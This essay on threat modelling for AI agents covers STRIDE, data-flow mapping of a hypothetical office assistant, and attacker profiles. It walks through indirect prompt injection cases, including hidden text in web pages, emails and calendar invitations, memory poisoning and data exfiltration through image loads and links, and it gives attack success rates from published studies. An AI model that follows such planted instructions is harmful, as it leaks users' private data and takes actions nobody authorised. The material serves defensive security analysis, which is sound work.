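# Threat modelling for AI systems when the attackers are unknown

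## Threat models with and without a named attacker

A threat model is a structured account of how hostile action could harm a system and what the people responsible for the system do about it. Microsoft has had written methods for threat modelling since 1999, and most large software makers now do something similar. AI systems add a new difficulty because many of them read web pages, emails and shared documents, and anyone who can put words into one of those can try to steer the system. The operator often won't know who that person is.

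Most people can already do threat modelling, even if they don't call it that. Adam Shostack, who looked after threat modelling for Microsoft's product teams, observes in *Threat Modeling* (2017) that anyone could start looking for weaknesses in a house they had never visited, because they know that houses have doors, locks and windows. Their mental picture of a house is the model, and for software the model is usually a diagram. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners define the activity as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, also include assessing the risks, proposing remedies and checking that somebody carries them out.

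"Threat model" has two common meanings, which Shostack compared in a 2007 post for Microsoft. Some security people who ask about a threat model mean "which attackers are you trying to stop?", while people at Microsoft meant "which attacks are you trying to stop?" The word "threat" is ambiguous in the same way. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* uses it to mean an action that can cause harm, but notes that some parts of the security world use it for the person who would take the action.

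A team that describes a possible attack, such as "an email could contain text that makes our assistant forward the user's inbox", has something it can test for and fix, whoever sends the email. If it only names likely attackers, such as "organised criminals", it has not yet said anything about its own system.

### Assets, attackers and software

Practitioners start a threat model from the assets, the attackers or the software. Shostack illustrates the three approaches with a house in *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, a magazine column of July 2008. Someone who thinks first of the family, the jewellery and the old photographs is working from assets. Someone who worries about burglars, or about children who might fall into the pool, is working from attackers. Walking round the outside and noting the picture window and the easily climbed tree is the equivalent of working from the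 software.

Microsoft chose to base its threat modelling on the software, so its engineers don't have to imagine an attacker. They draw a data flow diagram, which shows the pieces of code, the places where data is stored, the flows between them, and whatever lies outside the team's control, such as people and other systems. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries, where the two sides have different levels of privilege. A typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements, according to Shostack's 2008 workshop paper, *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*. The engineers then check the elements against a list known as STRIDE: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The method is slow and misses some threats. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018),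 a comparison of twelve methods written for the Software Engineering Institute, warns that the number of threats can grow rapidly as a system becomes more complex. It also cites a study in which STRIDE had a moderately low rate of false positives and a moderately high rate of false negatives.

Starting from assets works when it is obvious what is valuable, as with a database of credit card numbers. Shostack's 2007 counterexample was GDI, a graphics library. A security expert might be able to say what assets a graphics library owns, but he wrote that anyone else gets stuck. Microsoft nonetheless recommends starting from assets for AI. Its *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells teams to list what they are protecting, including users' safety and trust and the integrity of the system's instructions and actions. Such a list is probably worth making, since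 it forces a team to decide early what the system must never do. The list doesn't show how an attack would get in, so Microsoft also tells teams to map where untrusted data enters.

In the attacker-centred approach, analysts identify who might want to do harm and what they are capable of, then use this to work out what they would try. In *Attacker Lists*, Shostack (2014) reprints several lists of attackers that this approach has produced. Robert Barnard's list from 1988 runs from Derek, a 19-year-old addict who steals to pay for drugs, to the head of a militant cell with technical support from a small government. Intel's list has 22 kinds of attacker. Dave Aucsmith and two colleagues at Microsoft analysed FBI data on computer attacks and sorted the attackers by motivation and skill into eight personas, the first of which is a computer science freshman who attacks in the evenings and at weekends.

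By 2008 Shostack doubted that attackers were a good starting point for software makers. Attacker-centred work often calls for estimates of attackers' resources, capabilities and motivations. The makers of widely deployed software struggle to supply these estimates because the same product may run in a bank and in a primary school, which face different attackers. In the magazine column he acknowledged that the approach works very well against a foreign army with a known doctrine and weapons that take years to develop, but said it works less well against "a loosely organized group of anonymous hackers".

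Shostack's other objection was that many engineers did not understand the advice to think like an attacker. Microsoft gave this advice to ordinary engineers because it wanted them to model the threats to their own features, and many were reluctant to admit that it meant nothing to them. Shostack compares it to asking security experts to think like a professional chef. Larry Osterman, a Microsoft colleague whom he quotes in the 2007 post, had told developers many times to check a value on the server as well as in the client program, because the client talking to the server might be somebody else's code.

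Teams also argue over attacker lists. Once a team has agreed on "terrorist", someone asks whether a state is sponsoring the terrorist and giving him access to its laboratories. Shostack wrote in 2014 that many projects had floundered because attacker models are hard to create. There is some support for his view from outside Microsoft. Shevchenko and colleagues report that Persona non Grata, a method built on invented attackers with motives and skills, gives consistent results and few false positives but tends to detect only certain types of threat. That is roughly what one would expect, since an analyst picturing a particular attacker will look for what that attacker would do.

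Still, a list of attackers can be useful. It makes threats feel real to colleagues, and it suits people who run systems better than people who design them. *Practical Threat Modeling* (Potter, 2016) describes network operators who choose their controls with likely adversaries in mind, and managers who adjust spending the same way. Verizon derives its list (organised crime, state-affiliated groups, activists) from its own breach data and records which industries and regions each group targets, so a company can look up its own industry and region. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches* points out that penetration testers, whose job is to break in, need to understand the attacker as well as the system. In each case, someone either has evidence about real attackers or has the job of acting as one. Shostack advises design teams that want to start from attackers anyway to use a standard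 set.

A threat model can also describe attackers by their access, without naming anybody. The stock descriptions in Shostack + Associates' *Helpful Tools* (2014) include someone with user-level access to a machine, someone with administrator access and someone with physical access. Any number of people might fit each description. An attacker profile for an AI system builds on the same idea and adds the attacker's knowledge, effort and timing.

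### How an agent works

A language model is a program that, by itself, can only take in text and produce more text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can cause actions. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, built a small agent for their experiments whose parts are still typical. It could search the web, view the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read and send email, look things up in an address book, and write notes to a simple memory and read them back.

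A request passes through such a system in a loop:

1. The surrounding program assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. At the start this holds the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request.
2. The model writes out a call to a tool, for example a web search for a certain phrase.
3. The program runs the search and adds the results to the context.
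4. The model receives the longer text and produces either another tool call or an answer for the user.

Memory and retrieval use the same route. With memory, the agent saves notes during one session, and the program copies them back into the context in a later session. With retrieval, the program searches a store of documents for passages that seem relevant to the request and pastes them into the context.

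A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's web page as one body of text. Well-written conventional software keeps commands separate from data, so a shop's website can store a customer's name without ever running it as a command. Microsoft describes conversation and instruction as a single input stream, in which a model can interpret any text, including hostile text, as an instruction.

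Developers mark which parts of the context come from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to give those parts different weight. But models learn this weighting from training examples, so it can fail, and nothing in the basic design prevents a model from following an instruction on a web page. Developers also train models to be helpful and comply with requests, which can make them more likely to follow such instructions.

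### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a line telling any AI system reading it to talk like a pirate, and the assistant writes the summary in pirate speech. Greshake and colleagues produced the same accent in one of their tests, in which an agent running on GPT-4 fetched text from a mock attacker's server and then greeted its user like a pirate. The accent did no harm, but the person who chose it was neither the user nor the operator and could have given the agent a harmful instruction instead.

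Plain prompt injection is a little older than the indirect kind. In February 2023, a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's new Bing Chat to disclose its hidden opening instructions, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). Liu was the user of the session he attacked, and until then researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would be the user. Greshake and colleagues dropped that assumption the same month and gave the indirect attack its present name.

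The researchers tested this on Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in the user's browser. They used local test pages that the public could not encounter, and put instructions in a part of the pages that browsers do not display. Bing Chat followed the instructions. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the weather. The chatbot asked about his plans for the next day and, after he said he was a journalist, asked if he wrote under his real name. It later pressed him to follow a link. The planted text had set only the goal, and the model generated all the small talk. Bing Chat's filters also caught certain prompts when a user typed them but missed the same kind of prompt when it came from a page.

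In a short note of 1 March, *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, Simon Willison (2023) called having chatbots consume arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble". The evidence was more limited than the reaction might suggest. Greshake and colleagues offered demonstrations but did not measure success rates, their own agent saw only content that they had prepared for it, and their attack on a code-completion tool lost much of its effect inside larger programs. They did show that the attack is possible against a real product, and the weakness has lasted longer than the products they tested. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, August 2025) described an attack by a researcher named Bargury that began with a document on company meeting policies, shared to a potential victim's Google Drive. The document contained 300 words of instructions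 to ChatGPT in white text at size one.

### Why nobody can list the attackers

Shostack's doubt of 2008 concerned firms that sold one product to many different customers. Even a single in-house deployment is in the same position if its agent reads the open web. Its exposure depends on who can write what the agent reads, and nearly anyone can, through a web page, a social media post or an email. Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* gives the example of Albert Einstein's Wikipedia page. Somebody adds text in a font too small to see, and the next person who asks a chatbot about Einstein triggers it.

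Someone who plants text for an AI agent to read never has to approach the target. Breaking into a server requires connecting to it, which can leave a record. Planted text sits on a third party's website until an agent fetches it for a user, and the operator's log then shows a legitimate user and a routine page visit. The attacker may not know which systems will read the text, or ever learn that one did. As Greshake and colleagues note, such attacks can be untargeted and reach masses of people the attacker has never heard of.

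Aucsmith sorted his attackers by skill and motivation, but planted text is poor evidence of either. Greshake and colleagues judged that prompt injection takes less technical skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. A cunning conversation, like the one with the journalist, may reflect the model's abilities rather than the attacker's. The researchers also published all their attack prompts for others to study. Anyone can paste one into a page, so two pages with identical hidden text may have different authors.

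Attackers can use the same channel whatever their motive. Greshake and colleagues discuss undisclosed advertising, a fake gift-card offer that collects passwords, and states that want to identify journalists or spread propaganda. Aucsmith's bored freshman could use it to give the model a pirate accent. An operator who finds a hidden instruction to recommend a certain link can't tell for sure from the text whether a marketer or a thief put it there.

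A team can sometimes narrow down who an attacker might be. Far fewer people can edit a company's internal wiki than can publish a web page, and a hostile email that mentions an unannounced project probably comes from somebody close to it. A short list of suspects may then be worth writing down. But the team shortens that list by working out who can write where, which it can do from the system's design before any attack. Microsoft includes "Who is the adversary?" among the questions it puts to teams modelling AI systems. Asking does no harm, provided the rest of the analysis can go ahead without an answer.

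### The four questions

Shostack's own procedure can. It consists of four questions, which Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, puts in roughly these terms:

1. What is the team working on?
2. What could go wrong with it?
3. What will the team do about those problems?
4. Has the team done all this well?

In *How To Use This Book*, from Adam Shostack's 2014 textbook, the first question was "What are you building?" He later dropped "building" because it invites a team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts, instead of the part it can still easily change. Some practitioners fear that a narrower view will miss threats that appear only in the whole system. He acknowledges this fear, but answers that the wider the view, the less of the analysis a team can act on. For agents, the fear seems better founded than he allows. Adding an email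 tool to an agent changes what hostile text in every other source can cause, including sources the team never touched.

The first question comes first because a team ought to be able to answer it, whereas attackers, as Shostack put it in 2017, "may be harder to enumerate". For an agent, the answer is a map of where outside text enters the context and what the agent can do after reading it. To answer the second question, the team goes through the map and works out what hostile text at each entry point could cause, such as a payment or a leaked file. Answers to the third include adding a control, removing the feature, passing the risk to someone else and accepting it, and Microsoft insists that a team should rethink a feature it cannot defend without unacceptable harm. Answering the fourth partly means checking whether there is a diagram, whether the team filed its findings as bugs, and whether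 anyone fixed them. The rest is judgement, which for an agent needs evidence from tests in which someone gives it hostile text and records what it does.

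## Mapping where outside content enters and what it can reach

The map that answers Shostack's first question takes six steps:

1. Draw the data flows, meaning every route by which text reaches the model and every route by which its output leaves.
2. Mark the trust boundaries.
3. List every source of content.
4. Record who can write to each source.
5. Record where the system keeps the content, and for how long.
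6. List the sinks, which are the points where the system's output has an effect, such as sending mail, paying or running code.

For example, a firm of 200 people might give its staff an office assistant. The assistant is an agent that reads an employee's mail and calendar, opens web pages and reads documents on the firm's shared drive. It keeps a long-term memory for each employee, so someone who dislikes early meetings only has to say so once. It can also send mail from the employee's account and edit their calendar.

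On the data flow diagram, the model and its surrounding program sit in the middle, with the mail server, calendar, drive, memory store and web around them. Several of the arrows run both ways, most obviously the one for mail. The web arrow does too, because when the assistant opens a page, the program sends the page's address to someone else's server, and an address can contain data.

People disagree about where the trust boundaries go. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a proposal for reducing the private data that agents pass to tools, treats the boundary between user and agent as trusted because the user chose to interact. It treats the boundary between agent and tool as semi-trusted because the operator picked the tool but another company may run it. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) is stricter and treats every outside provider of documents or tools as untrustworthy. The stricter approach suits a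 team that can't identify its attackers. The boundary between user and agent also deserves scrutiny, because employees paste in text that other people wrote. Microsoft also treats the assembly of the prompt as a security boundary, and every source in the office assistant crosses it.

### Sources that teams miss

A team will list mail, web pages and shared documents because they are in the assistant's specification, but it may miss some of the text inside them. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a UT Austin slide deck for students, describes an email that looks like a missed-delivery notice but also carries hidden instructions. The team should therefore look at the raw text that the program passes to the model, which may include hidden text, file names, document properties, image descriptions and comments.

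In many offices anyone can send a calendar invitation, and its description is free text. This is easy to overlook because the team thinks of the calendar as something the assistant edits. Company records can also contain text written by outsiders. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes an attack on Salesforce's agent that Noma Security reported in September 2025. The instructions came in through a public web form for sales enquiries, so a stranger had written part of what looked like the company's own customer database.

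Tool descriptions are also a source, written by whoever maintains the tool. Skills are reusable packages of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, such as writing minutes. Startup files hold the operator's standing instructions, such as the agent's duties and house rules. Anyone who can edit a tool description, skill or startup file can instruct the agent. A skill may also search the web or read from memory while it runs, and *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) counts those steps as separate sources wherever an observer can see them.

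The model also writes some of its own input. When a conversation grows too long, many programs have the model replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. In February 2026 Willison reprinted a post by Summer Yue, who had told her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. Nobody had attacked her, but compaction can also carry a stranger's request into the summary without showing where it came from.

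Messages from other agents belong on the list even if the firm runs only one agent. A supplier's scheduling agent may email the office assistant, and anyone who has managed to steer the supplier's agent could write those emails.

### Sinks that look harmless

The assistant's two obvious sinks are sending mail and editing calendars. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the ways a tool could send data out as almost limitless. A tool can do it by making a request to a website, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Opening web pages is therefore a third sink, and the assistant's replies are a fourth. Mail that stays inside the firm can also leak data. In May 2026 Willison noted a report that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and that these could leak data when the user opened them because they could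 load images from outside.

The fifth sink is memory. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent programs' source code, lists the code that writes to memory as a sink, together with the code that builds the prompt. Both raise the question of whether the text is safe to place among trusted instructions. Writing a note to memory has no immediate effect outside the assistant, which is probably why teams leave memory off their lists of sinks.

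Hostile text can reach a sink without any of it appearing there. *Ghost in the Agent* calls the spread explicit if parts of the text appear in the output, and implicit if the text only influences the model's decision. For example, an email may get the assistant to cancel a meeting without any of the email's words appearing in the cancellation. To find out which sources reach which sinks, a team therefore has to check what else was in the context and which tools were available, because searching the output for copied phrases would miss implicit spread.

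### The map of the office assistant

With the sources and sinks listed, the firm can fill in the table. "All five" means mail, calendar edits, web requests, replies to the employee and memory.

| Source | Possible writers | How long it lasts | Reachable sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail, including attachments and hidden text | Anyone with an employee's address, including other firms' agents | Until someone deletes the message | All five, for the employee who received it |
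| Web pages | Anyone who can publish, edit or comment on a page | As long as the page stays up; its owner can change it between visits | All five, for any employee whose task leads to the page |
| Shared documents | The 200 employees, outside partners with edit access, and the authors of any text that someone pasted in | Often years | All five, for any employee whose task uses the document |
| Calendar entries | Employees, and anyone who can send an invitation | Until someone deletes the event | All five, for everyone invited |
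| Conversation summaries | The model, drawing on anything in the conversation | Until the conversation ends | All five, for the rest of that conversation |
| Long-term memory | The model, drawing on any other source | Until someone deletes the entry | All five, in that employee's later sessions |
| Tool descriptions | The makers of the mail, calendar and web tools | Until the maker changes them | All five, for all 200 employees |
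| Startup files and skills | The IT team, the skills' authors, and anyone else with write access | Until someone edits or removes them | All five, for all 200 employees |

Every row reaches all five sinks because the design puts all content into one context with every tool attached. If the firm offered fewer tools for some tasks, the last column would vary. As things stand, the rows differ mainly in who can write the content and how many employees are exposed to it. Few people can change a tool description, but a change affects the whole firm.

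UT Austin's slides include an exercise for turning a row into a threat. Students name the untrusted source, the protected asset, the dangerous sink and a plausible failure. For the office assistant, these might be a calendar invitation, the salary spreadsheet, outgoing mail, and the assistant mailing the spreadsheet to the person who sent the invitation.

Some failures happen without an attacker. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. The agent does both, but it sends sensitive data with the report. A team should therefore trace both private data and hostile text to the sinks.

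### Where dormant instructions can sit

The office assistant's table covers the text that the assistant reads. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) covers the whole system and identifies six locations where someone could introduce dormant behaviour, which stays hidden until a later condition triggers it. The last column of the condensed version below applies these locations to the office assistant. "Harness" is Matsuoka's word for the program around the model.

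| Location | How it gets in | How long it lasts | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, or an add-on that adjusts them | Hostile training data, or an altered or substituted copy | Travels with the model and survives clearing the context | The model itself |
| Persistent context or retrieval | A poisoned memory entry, stored document, summary or saved example | As long as someone keeps or synchronises the store | Memory and the shared drive |
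| Harness policy and extensions | A startup prompt, tool description, skill, plugin or approval rule | Across sessions or restarts, depending on the design | Startup files, skills and tool descriptions |
| Metadata that software interprets | Templates and settings packaged with a model | Travels with the package, without changing the weights | Relevant if the firm runs its own copy of a model |
| Ephemeral input | An email, web page, tool result or message from another agent | Normally ends with the context, unless something copies it | Mail, web pages and invitations |
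| Executable files | An unsafe installer, software library or script | As long as ordinary malicious software | The software that the assistant runs on |

The office assistant's table does not include the model, its packaging or the software underneath. A team that asks only "what does the assistant read?" will miss them. The team should add rows for them even if a supplier or the people who manage ordinary software are responsible for checking them.

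Matsuoka calls an implant durable if clearing the current context does not remove it. By that definition, a hostile email becomes durable only when the assistant saves part of it to memory, so the same text can move from one row to another. The shared drive is a borderline case because a document is ephemeral input while the assistant reads it, but the file stays on the drive, where the assistant may find it again next month.

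The evidence varies from row to row. Researchers have built working implants in model weights, memory and harness extensions, often with high success rates in controlled tests. For metadata, Matsuoka cites only what he calls an adjacent case, the use of a template in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. As of 5 August 2026, he had found no public record of an attack that went from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction across many agents. The table is a good reason to add a location to a map, but it can't support an estimate of how often attackers use that location.

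### Pairing sources with sinks

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes attacks in terms of sources and sinks, an approach borrowed from older security engineering. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker can't do much without both, so each pairing of a source with a sink is a possible attack. A system with eight sources and five sinks has 40 such pairs.

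OpenAI adopted this view because prompt injections have changed. Early ones were often blunt commands, but the effective ones now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people. Outside researchers reported one in 2025 that was written as a routine email about a restructuring. In testing, it worked half the time with one particular user request. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer support worker whose employer caps the refunds they can issue because it expects some customers to lie. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but its post gives no figures.

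Willison's test is quicker. A system fails if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, because an attacker can then trick it into handing over the data. His example is a connector that gave agents access to GitHub, where programmers store code. That single tool could read public reports that anyone could file, read private code, and publish changes. The office assistant also fails, and its mailbox alone supplies both the private data and the untrusted content. Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

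The test covers only theft, as Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. He welcomed Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* because it also covers changes of state, such as deleting a file. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's rule on Michael Bargury's site, asks whether "state" includes the agent's own stored notes, which matters for any assistant with a memory.

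Willison soon pointed out a gap in this rule too, writing in *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm together even without private data. Suppose the firm built a smaller assistant that could only read web pages and change meeting-room bookings, which anyone may see. It would pass Willison's test and Meta's rule, but a hostile web page could still make it cancel every booking for a week. These tests help spot a bad design early, but a system that passes them still needs the full list of pairs.

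### What attack catalogues add

Many teams start from a catalogue of known attacks instead of a map. One of the best known is ATLAS, maintained by the research organisation MITRE, which covers the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems and ways to counter them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique, and "feasible" means somebody has shown it to work in a research setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly.

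OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes shorter lists. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 Top 10 for applications built on language models begins with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. The ranking relies heavily on practitioners' judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but it can't be confirmed from those databases.

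OWASP has a separate list of ten risks for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list and names a specific incident for six of the risks, including memory poisoning. It names none for messages between agents, which are also on the list.

None of these catalogues covers the firm's own configuration, such as the fact that its calendar accepts invitations from strangers or that a former supplier can still edit a folder on the shared drive. A team can also see a path from a source to a sink before anyone has used it, whereas a catalogue includes a technique only after someone has discovered and submitted it. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine matches ATLAS and the OWASP lists to the second of the four questions, what could go wrong, and says that "taxonomy alone is insufficient".

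Catalogues work better as a check on a finished map. The team takes each technique in the catalogue and looks for the row it would enter through. If there is no such row, either the technique doesn't apply or the team has missed a source. A firm that left memory off its map would probably notice when it reached OWASP's entry on memory poisoning.

### How a map goes wrong

These maps go out of date. Microsoft tells teams to model the system as it really operates, because design documents tend to simplify it. The Salesforce attack relied on an outdated list. The company let its pages load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired, and nobody had checked whether Salesforce still owned it. The researchers registered the domain and showed that customer data arrived on their own server.

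The office assistant's map will be out of date as soon as somebody connects the assistant to the expenses system. One way to catch this is to list every source that appeared in the model's context and every tool it called over a week of logs, then compare that list with the map. Microsoft already recommends logging prompts and context so that teams can investigate incidents.

A map can also be wrong from the start if the team trusts a store because it belongs to the system. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a threat model for a healthcare system, divides the system into eight trust zones. It treats flows between zones as possible attack paths and assumes that flows inside a zone are secure, which keeps the analysis manageable. But if the firm drew the assistant's memory in the same zone as the program that reads it, nobody would examine the flow from memory into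 the context.

Access controls can give the same false comfort. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, says to treat web pages, emails and uploaded documents as hostile, in contrast to "vetted access-controlled corpora". Vetting matters because the permissions on a shared drive only establish who could save a file, and an employee may have copied half of it from a website.

Memory is the hardest case. Suppose a stranger's email asks for copies of all invoices to go to a new address, and the assistant saves a note to send them there. In a later session, the program will load the note as the employee's own preference, even though the stranger chose its content. The safe rule is to assume that anyone who could write to any part of the context when the assistant saved an entry could also have written the entry.

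*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) gives a formal version of this rule. Once an untrusted source enters the context, everything the model writes counts as untrusted until a procedure outside the model clears it. The rule is burdensome because an assistant that reads mail at the start of a session would write untrusted notes for the rest of it, and nearly every memory entry would be marked untrusted.

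The firm could make the mark more useful by letting employees enter preferences on a settings page and having ordinary code copy them into memory. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory that holds both entries the program writes at the user's request and entries the agent decides to keep. Only the employee chooses the words on the settings page, so entries from that page should have their own row on the map.

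## Describing an attacker whose identity is unknown

For the office assistant's incoming mail, the map's "possible writers" column lists "anyone with an employee's address", which is too broad to design defences against. One stranger might paste a published attack into a single email, while another might send fifty versions over a month and read the assistant's replies. Both belong in the same row, but a control that stops the first may not stop the second.

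An attacker profile records these differences in access, knowledge, effort and timing. A team can write one by answering five questions:

1. What can the attacker write that the system may read?
2. What does the attacker know about the system?
3. How often can the attacker try?
4. Does the attacker see the results?
5. Is the attacker present when the attack takes effect?

At least three profiles fit the mail row. A one-off sender copies a published attack into one email, knows nothing about the firm and never checks whether the attack worked. A persistent sender also starts with no knowledge of the firm, but sends many versions and learns from the assistant's replies. A rehearsed sender has an account with the same assistant, practises the attack on it first, and knows which controls the firm uses. None of them needs to be present when an employee asks the assistant to go through the mail.

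The firm can change some of the answers. If the assistant never replies to strangers, the persistent sender gets no feedback and has to guess. But the firm can't stop anyone from opening an account with the same supplier, so it has to plan for a sender who has rehearsed.

### Older attackers without names

Cryptographers were describing opponents by what they could do long before anyone attacked an AI system. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military cryptography with six principles for a good cipher system. One was that an army should be able to lose the system to the enemy without harm, so only the key has to stay secret. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle assume that the enemy has their method, though they don't have to publish it.

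For the office assistant, this means assuming that a stranger knows the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions. That seems reasonable, given how soon Kevin Liu got Bing Chat to disclose its instructions. The analogy is weaker for the key, because an assistant has no obvious equivalent of the one small part of a cipher that can stay secret and that its users can replace.

A century later, Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983) described an attacker on a computer network, called a saboteur. He can obtain any message that crosses the network. He is also a legitimate user, so he can start a conversation with anyone, and other users may start one with him. Dolev and Yao assumed nothing about who he was or why he wanted to read other people's messages.

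"On the Security of Public Key Protocols" (Dolev and Yao, 1983) gives an example in which a saboteur who can intercept messages and send his own reads a secret message without breaking the encryption. With public key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message to Bob, but only Bob can decrypt it. Suppose Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, and Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the same message for the sender and returning it. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message and sends it to Bob under his own name. Bob follows the rules and returns the message encrypted for the saboteur, who can then read it.

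Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text solves the problem, and Dolev and Yao proved that the improved version is secure whatever the saboteur does with his powers. Surprisingly, adding another layer of encryption makes it breakable again. They wanted a precise model because informal arguments about security are prone to this kind of error.

Under the model, the saboteur also can't break the encryption or tamper with the public directory of keys. Any profile needs limits like these, because no system can withstand an attacker who can do everything. A stranger who emails the office assistant is weaker than the saboteur in one respect, since he can't read the firm's other mail. But the firm can't expect a similar proof, because nobody can list every text that would make a language model misbehave, whereas Dolev and Yao could define every message the saboteur could construct.

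Research on attacks against machine learning, known as adversarial machine learning, describes attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. "Goal" here means an effect on the system, so a marketer and a thief could have the same goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) sorts goals into causing particular wrong outputs, making the system unusable and extracting private information, and separates attacks on a few chosen victims from indiscriminate ones. For an agent, a goal usually corresponds to one of the sinks on the map.

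An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues, also titled *SoK*, ranks attackers by how much access they have to a system and its data. Against the same network intrusion detector, an insider who has the detector's model is stronger than an eavesdropper who sees only the network traffic.

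In this scheme, an attacker's capabilities are usually the ability to change the training data or the inputs to a finished model. Changing an agent's memory fits neither description well, because a stranger can do it long after training and the change affects later tasks. An attacker profile for an agent therefore also has to cover timing.

### Three published profiles

Three studies show how widely the answers to the five questions can vary. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who tries to plant a false memory in an assistant without access to its memory store. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sanitiser, which removes injected instructions from outside text before the model receives it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*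 (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares programs that search for working injections.

| Question | Pulipaka and colleagues | Datta and colleagues | Hofer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker write? | Documents, web pages, emails or code that a user gives to the assistant | Any part of the websites, documents or emails that the system retrieves | Emails, documents or web pages that the agent fetches during a task |
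| What does the attacker know? | Nothing about the model's weights, the system prompt or the stored memories | The exact system prompt, the model's weights and the basic defences | The prompt templates and tools; in some tests also the weights or the user's exact task |
| How often can the attacker try? | Repeatedly in rehearsal, before planting anything | Repeatedly, by trial and error | Repeatedly, in four separate searches for each attack |
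| Does the attacker see results? | In rehearsal, but not in the user's later sessions | Yes | Yes, during the search |
| Is the attacker present when the attack takes effect? | No | Not specified | No, the user's own task sets it off |

All three attackers write outside content, and none of them can edit the operator's instructions. The main difference is in what they know.

Datta and colleagues assume the most knowledgeable attacker, one who knows the system prompt and the model's weights, because they are testing a defence. A sanitiser that withstands this attacker should also withstand people who know less. They consider strong attackers realistic because defensive software often stays the same while outsiders query it repeatedly. DataSentinel, one of the detectors they discuss, relies on a secret that an attacker can extract.

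Testing against the strongest attacker covers weaker ones only if the test uses the best attack that attacker could mount, and a white-box test doesn't guarantee this. In tests by Hofer and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, a white-box method succeeded in 24.1% of attempts. A black-box method, in which another language model wrote the attacks and revised them after reading the agent's responses, succeeded in 45.2%. An attacker with the weights could also use the black-box method, so the gap shows that the white-box method was worse at finding attacks, not that having more access is a disadvantage.

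Hofer and colleagues also separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the task. In some tests, the attack program was given the user's exact request and the files and names the agent would find. In others, it had to write one attack for many different tasks. Success rates on Qwen3-4B were almost the same, at 44.6% and 45.2%, so the firm probably gains little from keeping its employees' requests secret.

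Being able to practise on the real target seems to matter more. White-box attacks developed on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on three commercial models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and at most 7.7% of the time on a fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But nearly anyone can pay to use a commercial model, so a firm shouldn't assume that an attacker will have to practise on something else.

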